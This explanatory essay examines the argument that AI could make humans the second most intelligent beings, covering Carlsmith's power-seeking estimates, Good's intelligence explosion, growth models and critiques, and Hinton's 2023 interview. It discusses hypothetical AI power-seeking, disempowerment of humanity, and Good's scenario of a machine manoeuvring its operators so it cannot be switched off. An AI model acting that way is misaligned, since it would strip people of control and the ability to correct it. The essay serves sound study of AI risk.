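# Could AI Outpace Human Intelligence? The "Second Most Intelligent Being" Argument for Existential Risk

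## The argument that a more intelligent machine could endanger humanity

The second species argument is one of the best-known reasons for thinking that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, not the other way around, and the reason seems to be intelligence rather than strength. If engineers build machines more intelligent than people, people may find themselves in the chimpanzees' position. In a 2023 television interview, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton brought the argument to a wide audience when he warned that humans could become the second most intelligent beings on the planet.

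Versions of the idea go back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy alongside such machines the "gorilla problem". Other writers draw comparisons with ants, chickens, chess engines, Spanish conquistadors or babies. These comparisons are easy to remember, but they also make it easy to accept the conclusion without noticing how many separate claims it depends on. Two critics who both reject the conclusion may be rejecting different claims.

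### The terms

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations. A chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else has little intelligence in this sense. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) uses the word differently in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He means a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and says he does not mean "achieving objectives".

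The definition of intelligence determines which step of the argument is doubtful. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the more intelligent of two rivals will tend to get its way almost by definition, but it is doubtful that any machine will exceed people in so demanding a sense. If intelligence is a bundle of mental skills, it is easier to believe that machines will surpass people, but whether those skills bring power over others is a question of fact. The argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through if it relies on the second definition to show that machines will surpass people and on the first to conclude that they will gain power over them.

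The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some arguments for concern do not require machines that capable. Carlsmith's requires only that machines outdo the best people at certain tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, healthy and in large numbers, but permanently lose any say in what happens next. The comparison with other species covers both outcomes, since humans have driven some animals extinct and control many others.

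Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Carlsmith reserves the word "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives. If a company sets a program to make money on the stock market and it loses money because it misjudged a share price, Carlsmith does not count the failure as misalignment, because the program was pursuing the right objective. A misaligned system competently pursues the wrong objective. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and a failure like the trading program's to an employee giving a bad presentation.

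The usual definitions of misalignment are broad. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that they would count a system as misaligned if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, even though it would threaten nobody. An argument that misalignment will lead to catastrophe therefore has to show that the misalignment will be of a severe and particular kind.

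### The argument in four steps

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a group that researches the future of AI, breaks the second species argument into four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animal species mainly because humans have superior abilities to think and to coordinate.
2. So if another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
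3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

Anyone who accepts steps 2 and 3 has to accept step 4, but both of those steps have problems. Step 2 opens with "so", as if a rule about every more able newcomer followed from an explanation of one episode in natural history. The words "in effect" in step 3 obscure a difference between a species and a very capable piece of software. A species is a population of creatures that look after their own interests, and the software might have no interests.

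The steps make no claim about what the machines would want. The omission is easier to see in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a version that Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in August 2024. They explain human dominance by the outcome of conflicts: when humans and other animals want the same land, the humans usually get it. This explains who wins a conflict but gives no reason to expect one. The argument's conclusion is that humans will lose control of the future and that the future will lose most of its value. The loss of value follows only if the machines use their control for ends that people would find bad or worthless. A machine that wanted what people want could be far more able than they are, and hold a great deal of power, without causing that loss.

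Several of the people AI Impacts quotes in support of the argument seem to have thought it needed another premise. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth if AI systems "don't want to obey us". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have, by which he meant dominance. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) gives a two-sentence version of the argument and a third sentence that he adds when there is time: if superintelligent AIs end up with goals that conflict with human interests, people will not be able to stop them. All three remarks are conditional on a clash of goals, and whether one will occur needs further argument.

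AI Impacts also lists an argument called "competent non-aligned agents", which addresses the question directly. Its premises are that humans will build systems that pursue goals on their own, that humans will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that developers or competition will favour highly competent systems, which will gain the power to reach their goals. The conclusion is that the future will go in a direction that is bad for people. This version drops the comparison with other species and makes the claim about goals a premise that critics can dispute. AI Impacts notes the obvious objection, that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for humans. It also notes that corporations pursue goals and have more power than any individual, yet have not so far ended humanity. Carlsmith answers that corporations consist of people,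 so human abilities limit them and human values guide them, and that neither would be true of an organisation with no humans in it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his 2021 report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Near the start, he calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight", then moves on to an argument about machines with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning the power-bringing skills already mentioned. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve their objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their model is good enough to show, for example, what they could do with more computing power or what would happen if people tried to switch them off. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith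 calls a machine with all three properties an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

His six premises concern the period up to 2070. The table uses Thorstad's short labels for them, and its last column gives the running product of the probabilities.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
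| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
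| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability after the first is conditional, which means that Carlsmith estimated it on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true. This is why he may multiply them even though the premises plainly depend on one another:

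P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

= 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The third and fourth premises address the question that the species argument passes over. They concern systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives. Carlsmith expects these systems to seek power in particular because power helps with almost any objective. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but argues that an agent can find it useful without pursuing it to the point of disempowering everyone else.

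Carlsmith also explains his doubts about each premise. On incentives, he thinks that collections of specialised programs might do most of the valuable work with no strategically aware planner among them. On alignment difficulty, he argues that a developer needs a system to behave well only on the inputs it will actually receive, not on every possible input, which he expects would be very difficult. Developers can also train hard against visible power-seeking, restrict what a system can do, and test it before release. On power-seeking, he expects smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings. On disempowerment, he observes that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control.

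Carlsmith made the 65% forecast for the first premise in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and he invites readers to substitute their own forecasts. Someone who now regards APS systems as certain to become possible by 2070, and changes only that figure, gets an overall estimate of about 8%. Someone who keeps the 65% but doubles both of the 40% figures gets about 21%. On these numbers, disagreement about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a failure matters more than disagreement about whether APS systems will become possible by 2070.

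Carlsmith puts little weight on the exact result. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not break the new figure down by premise.

### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

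Some readers thought the method had made the estimate too low, an objection known as the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability, so each extra stage lowers the product, whatever the facts are. Someone who never goes above 90% for any claim will give at most 53% to a conclusion that needs six claims, and at most 35% to the same conclusion if the argument is divided into ten.

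Carlsmith raises this problem and adds that people find it hard to fully suppose that the earlier premises are true. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, both warnings and safeguards have failed. A person who took that in might well give the fifth premise more than 40%. The conclusion could also come true in other ways. For instance, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. For this reason, Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two.

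Carlsmith's critics thought the risk was much higher than his estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, called the figure "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. A commenter in the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that the estimate implies about 95% confidence that no catastrophe will happen by then, which seemed to the commenter like a lot of confidence. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the starting point. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, but one could instead ask what would have to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that requires several successes in a row, then lowering the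 probability a little at each stage, as Carlsmith does, will make safety look improbable instead of disaster.

Carlsmith replied in the discussion of the draft that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things must be true together. He also reworked the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference, because he had the six-premise answer in mind when he chose the new probabilities. He concedes that the exercise probably does not do much to remove the bias. The distortions also do not all push the estimate in the same direction. He suspects that detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong, and he notes that most of the people he discusses these matters with already worry about them. The objection about stages is a good reason to distrust the 5%, but it does not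 by itself provide a better estimate.

### How an argument by analogy works

The species comparison is an argument by analogy and uses no probability estimates. In an argument of this kind, a known case has two features and a new case has the first, so the new case probably has the second as well.

The strength of this kind of argument depends on the connection between the two features. Suppose a car's brakes fail because the manufacturer fitted a faulty brake line. Someone who owns another car of the same model and year then has reason to worry, but someone who owns a different model in the same colour does not. If the owner of the matching car has already replaced the brake line, the worry goes away, however alike the two cars are otherwise. A difference that weakens the inference from one case to the other, like the new brake line, is called a disanalogy. Most differences don't weaken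 the inference, because they have no bearing on whatever produced the result in the known case.

The species argument draws on the case of humans and chimpanzees, in which humans are much more intelligent and control the chimpanzees' fate. One can question whether greater intelligence brings such control, as Carlsmith does when he remarks that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. One can also look for differences between that case and AI, and Carlsmith thinks the most important one concerns origins. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will design and train the machines and can decide whether to use them. In his 2024 essay he makes the same point about a comparison with visitors from space: "we get to build the aliens in question".

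The argument would be weaker if building a machine gave its builders control over its goals, but the evidence so far is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to collect keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. The researchers had complete control of the training and still produced a goal they had not intended. Thorstad sees little cause for alarm in such cases. He argues that they mostly involve very simple systems, and that a language model trained on text about nearly every subject is much less likely to make this kind of mistake. Carlsmith leaves open whether people's control over the process will be enough.

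Some differences between brains and computers strengthen the inference. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run two billion cycles a second, and engineers can copy or edit a program far more easily than anyone can copy a brain. These speeds are weak evidence of how fast a machine would reason, because a cycle is not equivalent to a thought. But the differences suggest that the gap between people and machines might eventually be larger than the gap between chimpanzees and people.

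Carlsmith calls the species argument "very far from airtight logic", but he still uses it. He values it as an intuition pump, a philosopher's term for a short story that prompts a judgement without proving it. When he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, he often says that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. The comparison serves that purpose if it gives a listener some reason to ask whether the features that matter in the known case will be present in the new one, even if it does not show that disaster is likely. Answering that comes down to five questions.

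- **Can machines overtake us?** The third of the four steps takes this for granted. Good's self-improving machine is the classic reason for believing it.
- **Can minds be ranked?** To call anyone the second most intelligent being is to assume a scale on which people and machines both have a place. A calculator already beats everyone at sums.
- **Does intelligence bring control?** The gorilla problem depends on the answer, and the mother who does what her baby wants looks like an exception.
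- **Why would a machine harm us?** Comparisons with ants and chickens are attempts to explain how harm could come about without hatred.
- **Can ability overcome our head start?** People begin with the factories, the armies and the off switches. Those who think this would not save them point to chess engines and to the Spanish conquest of the Americas.

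## I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines could improve themselves past us

I. J. Good based his argument on the observation that designing a machine takes intelligence, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could design its own successor. Earlier writers had also expected machines to surpass their makers, but for other reasons.

### Butler and Turing

In June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". The English writer Samuel Butler had sent it under the pseudonym Cellarius, according to the reference site History of Information. Butler described machines as a kind of mechanical life that evolves much as animals do, and he asked what creature would rule the earth after humans. He answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that, over the ages, people would find themselves "the inferior race". He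 proposed destroying every machine at once.

In Butler's account, people improve the machines, adding a little more power and self-regulation every day, so the machines never have to redesign themselves. This makes it slower than Good's version but easier to believe, since it requires only that people keep improving their tools.

Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, took up the idea in two BBC radio talks. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* recounts his remark in one of them, which the Turing Archive dates to 15 May 1951, that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" In the other, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, broadcast on a discussion programme called The '51 Society, he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not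 die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's remarks about intelligent machines, quotes the passage at length. Turing's tone is partly comic; he had just reassured intellectuals worried about their jobs that they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines.

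Turing expected machines to improve through learning and conversation. The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to Good's idea in his 1949 lectures, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012). He thought that a simple machine could build only machines simpler than itself, but that above some critical level of complexity, each machine could build a more complex one, and the process could become "explosive".

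### Good's argument step by step

Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gave an early version of the argument. Good proposed that engineers start by building a machine as clever as a small lizard. He thought this step might be the main difficulty, because the ancestors of the human baby had taken billions of years to evolve and its human form only about a million. Engineers who had built the lizard could probably build the baby at many times the expense, and a little more money would get them to the level of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how its own parts worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

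His best-known statement of the argument came in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes up only a few sentences, which combine six steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than the people who built it.
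4. So it could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still.
5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition in step 1 already places the machine ahead of every human being, so Good's argument is about what would happen after people had built such a machine. It gives no reason to think that they can. The philosopher David Chalmers tries to supply one in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He suggests that people will probably reach human-level AI by what he calls an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Having children is not an extendible method, because parents can produce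 a human mind but cannot then adjust the process to produce a slightly better one. Programming and machine learning do seem to be extendible, so if one of them takes engineers to human level, there is no obvious reason why progress should stop exactly there.

Step 4 is also less secure than it looks. Suppose that people, who score 100 on some scale of design ability, build a machine that scores 110. That machine builds one that scores 115, which builds one that scores 117.5, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none ever reaches 120. An explosion also requires that the gains not shrink so quickly that their total stays below a fixed limit.

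Good considered ways the process might fail. In 1962 he observed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise, and judged it "odds on" that it did not. These were guesses, and his dates were wrong. In 1965 he still thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

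### The condition that the machine be docile

People who quote Good often leave out his proviso, which makes the machine's benefit depend on control. The collection of his sayings at organism.earth, for example, ends the sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make," so it reads as simple praise for the machine. Good did want people to build an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

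The proviso is odd because Good expected the machine to explain how to control it. People would have to rely on the machine's advice before they knew how to make the machine trustworthy. Good had put the problem more directly in 1959, when he wrote that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

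By 1970 Good was arguing that people could not count on switching the machine off. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, the machine recommends older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs as its operators and suggests paying them well. Later it replaces them with robots. Each recommendation looks like ordinary, sensible management. Good concluded that people should watch machines' motives as carefully as they watch politicians'.

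The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought Good had still not addressed the worst consequence of his argument. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He thus connected Good's argument about self-improvement to the comparison between species.

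### How fast could it go?

Good did not work out the speed of the explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the usual way of modelling it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The model is a single equation:

dI/dt = kI^r

Here, I is the intelligence of the best machine, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r is the return on intelligence, which measures how much a more intelligent machine speeds up further progress. Every time I doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r. If r is 1, the speed doubles too. If r is 0.5, it rises by about 41%, and if r is 1.5, it nearly triples.

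If I starts at 1, the solution is I = e^(kt) when r is 1, and otherwise

I(t) = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

The table sets k at 1 per year and follows three values of r.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

In the last column, machine intelligence passes every finite level before the end of the second year. Mathematicians call this a singularity, which means only that the curve has a vertical asymptote. The other two curves have no vertical asymptote, but they also pass any fixed level eventually. If human ability is 4 on this scale, a machine with r at 0.5 matches it after two years and needs another four years to reach 16. With r at 1, going from 4 to 16 takes about 17 months, and with r at 1.5 it takes six months. People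 end up second in all three cases, but r determines how long they have to react.

The value of r depends on a contest between two effects, which economists first studied in human research. More researchers make more discoveries, though doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the output, because some of them duplicate one another's work. Meanwhile the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more effort. Ord describes how Tom Davidson and colleagues apply this to AI. If AI systems can do research as well as people, then doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. The return then comes out as

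r = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how well extra researchers add to the total and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates towards a singularity if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, for example, r is 1.3. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential.

In this version of the model, machines become cheaper and more numerous but not more intelligent, and Ord points out that it is really a model of a labour explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence.

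### Why a real process would hit limits first

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects intelligence to become infinite. The equation treats improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can contribute anything. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity.

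An example that Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, illustrates the point. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and that each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed at which they work. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which point the speed is infinite. Now suppose that nobody can design and manufacture a new generation of chips in less than six months. The first three doublings still take three and a half years, but each one after that takes six months. After four years the computers are 16 times as fast as they were at the start, and from then on their speed quadruples every year, which is very rapid but ordinary exponential growth.

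Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the model stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print circuits onto chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off near some ceiling.

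Several things could create a ceiling. Silicon chips and neural networks might have limits far below what other designs could achieve, and training data might lack the information needed for some skills. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn certain things. Ord also allows that progress might stall early because of weaknesses in the AI that began the process. A ceiling would reassure people only if it were low enough. One at a thousand times human ability would stop the explosion in the mathematical sense, but humans would still be the second most intelligent beings.

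For the same reason, Ord does not find the absence of a singularity comforting. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, and safety research and public institutions might not keep up.

### Chollet: no mind improves on its own

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, attacked Good's argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). His main complaint was that Good treats intelligence as a property of a brain or a machine in isolation. Chollet argues that intelligence also depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He doubts that a newborn human brain inside an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. A person's abilities depend in the same way on language, books, tools and other people. He concludes that improving only the brain would soon stop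 helping, because the surroundings would become the limit.

Chollet adds that billions of human brains have existed, and none has designed a mind more intelligent than itself. Civilisation as a whole may do so, but it is a different kind of thing from a single clever machine. He also notes that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, which produces instruments and methods that help scientists do more science. Yet he thinks science advances at a roughly steady rate despite enormous growth in the number of scientists and their spending, because later problems are harder and larger groups are more difficult to coordinate.

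These points count heavily against the idea of one isolated machine rewriting its own code until it outthinks everyone. They count for less against a company that runs thousands of copies of an AI system. Those copies would have the scientific literature, the company's computers and one another to work with, and so would have the surroundings that Chollet considers essential. The argument from the record of billions of brains has a similar weakness, because no single brain has ever built an airliner either. Organisations build them. If organisations can also produce a machine that surpasses people, the important question is how much faster they would work with its help.

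The comparison with science is harder to answer. Human science has had a growing supply of researchers for centuries and has not exploded. The best reply is that scientific discoveries affect the number of scientists only slowly and indirectly, while an improvement in AI software could double the number of AI systems doing research almost at once. Whether this would be enough for an explosion depends on how much harder the next improvement is to find, and Chollet may still be right about that.

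### Thorstad: too little evidence for so much growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improvement would produce very fast growth in intelligence. He thinks that sustained, accelerating growth would be extraordinary, and that people who predict it should have correspondingly strong evidence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that Thorstad's paper may be one of the two strongest sceptical pieces.

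One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a regularity called Moore's law, but only because companies kept hiring more researchers. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers to achieve each doubling as it had in the early 1970s.

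Another reason is bottlenecks. A research project might take ten weeks, of which people spend eight thinking and programming and two waiting for experiments to run. An AI system that thinks and programs a hundred times faster cuts the eight weeks to about half a day, but the experiments still take two weeks. The whole project becomes slightly less than five times faster, and thinking even faster can't raise that above five. To do better, the AI system has to learn as much from fewer or shorter experiments. It might be able to, since good researchers waste fewer experiments than bad ones, but that is an additional claim.

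Rendall and colleagues report a related doubt about AI's effects on the wider economy. Even when an idea is brilliant, someone still has to buy the equipment, manufacture the product and fit it into existing practice. These steps would slow economic growth more than they would slow an AI system working on its own software.

Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in ability. Chess programs, for example, needed exponentially more computing power to gain strength at a steady rate. But this argument depends on the scale used. Players usually measure chess strength in Elo points, and Ord explains that the Elo scale is logarithmic. A program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year. No one has shown that either scale is the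 right measure of the program's intelligence, so progress can appear to slow down or speed up because of the choice of scale.

### Chalmers on diminishing returns

Chalmers defends a more cautious argument than Good's. He distinguishes human-level AI, AI that is more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, which he pictures as at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that each would lead to the next unless something prevented it, such as a war, an accident, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or machines not to continue.

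The key premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers should then be able to design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Repeating a 10% gain 25 times multiplies intelligence by about 11, whereas the halving gains described earlier never add up to much. The argument depends on which pattern is closer to the truth.

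Chalmers argues that returns could well be greater than proportionate. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was small compared with the whole range of possible minds, yet Turing helped invent the computer while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad does not accept that such an example can support a general law, because it concerns one man at a time when a very important discovery was easy to make. Someone with Turing's gifts working on chip design today would probably make a much smaller difference, as one would expect if ideas were getting harder to find.

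Chalmers has a better reply to the complaint that intelligence is too vague to measure. The argument needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as skill at AI research, and other important abilities that rise along with it, so it doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. If AI systems become extremely good at AI research and their abilities in science, persuasion and planning rise too, they will have overtaken people in the ways that matter to the argument, however we define intelligence. The weak point is the assumption that these other abilities will rise with skill at AI research. Ord notes that much recent progress comes from training on tasks with answers a computer can check, and he thinks performance might level off on tasks without such answers.

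### The record of 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025, sceptics could say that nothing like Good's process had ever happened. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that no AI design had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human direction. Training results still followed established trends, with no sudden acceleration, and no leading model had invented a fundamentally new design. This is good evidence that no intelligence explosion was under way, but it is weaker evidence against Good's argument, because the argument begins with a machine that is better than any person at designing machines, and nobody had built one.

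AI systems have since taken on much more of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those estimates, so they need outside confirmation. Rendall and colleagues think AI's current role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

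If so, progress should be getting faster. The research organisation METR measures the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and at more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The January results implied that the length had doubled about every three months since 2024, roughly twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019.

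METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it tested in early 2026, at 16 hours or more. The longest tasks in its collection also take 16 hours, and METR says it cannot reliably measure anything higher. Ord raises a problem that longer tasks would not fix. The time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time that a machine runs before it breaks down. If a system improves from one mistake in 10 tasks to one in 100 and then one in 1,000, the gap between failures grows tenfold each time, while reliability rises only from 90% to 99% and then 99.9%. A system that never failed would have an infinite time horizon, but this would mean only that it was perfectly reliable at routine computer work. It might still be unable to learn on the job or have an original idea.

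Epoch AI, another research organisation, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The best score on it rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. Larger investments and new training methods are more likely causes than self-improvement, since AI systems were writing very little of the code at Anthropic at the time and presumably not much more elsewhere. In September 2026 Epoch put the rate since late 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the growing share of research done by AI has not yet produced a visible second acceleration on this index. It may be too soon to expect one, because the largest changes Anthropic reports happened within a few months and a better research process takes time to produce a better model.

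Even a clear acceleration would be hard to interpret. Suppose the best machines improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the standard equation, a growth rate that keeps rising means that r is above 1 and a singularity is coming. Ord shows that if this pattern continued, intelligence would rise roughly in line with e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential growth but never becomes infinite. He concludes that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training a model. If those times kept shrinking as AI systems took over the work, that would suggest the feedback Good described had begun to matter. The bottleneck Thorstad describes would still be limiting progress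 if generation times stayed the same because every new model needed months of computing.

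## The 2023 television interview that called humans second most intelligent

Good expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, agreed in an interview with Scott Pelley that CBS broadcast on its news programme *60 Minutes* on 8 October 2023. Hinton had worked for about fifty years on neural networks, the technology behind chatbots, and had left Google that May, partly so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

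### Who said it

The transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) begins with Pelley asking whether humanity knows what it is doing. Hinton said no and added that "for the first time ever we may have things more intelligent than us". When Pelley asked about the AI systems of the day, Hinton said that they understand, are intelligent, and have experiences in the same sense as people do. He did not think they were conscious, because they probably lacked much self-awareness, but he expected them to become conscious in time. Pelley then asked, "And so human beings will be the second most intelligent beings on the planet?" Hinton replied, "Yeah."

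The famous phrase is therefore Pelley's. Hinton accepted it, so the idea can fairly be reported as his view, but his own words were more cautious. He said that machines "may" be more intelligent than people, that a takeover was possible, and that his main message was how uncertain everything was.

Later reports left out both Pelley and the caution. Two days after the broadcast, Hogg (2023) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* that Hinton expected AI to become self-aware in time, and that this would make humans the second most intelligent beings. In August 2026 the news site Infobae wrote that, according to Hinton, humans had already fallen to second place, although Pelley had asked about the future. Hinton was still talking about the future in May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that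 he predicted AI would outdo the best mathematicians within a decade and might approach Einstein within twenty years.

The wording matters because many people accept the claim on Hinton's authority. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* describes a conference where people accepted as fact that superintelligence is coming "based on Hinton’s word alone". Hinton does have reasons for the claim, which others can check.

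### Why the argument does not need consciousness

Pelley's "and so" made humans' second place sound like a consequence of machine consciousness, and Hogg's report made the link explicit. But if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a machine can be highly intelligent without feeling anything. A chess program can beat its opponent whether or not it enjoys winning, and a program that broke into a bank's computers would do the same damage whether or not it was conscious.

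Carlsmith describes a kind of self-awareness that matters to the risk, which he calls strategic awareness. It includes a system's knowledge that people might switch it off, which can guide the system's plans even if it feels nothing. Hinton may have had something like strategic awareness in mind when he said that current systems lacked self-awareness and were "in that sense" not conscious.

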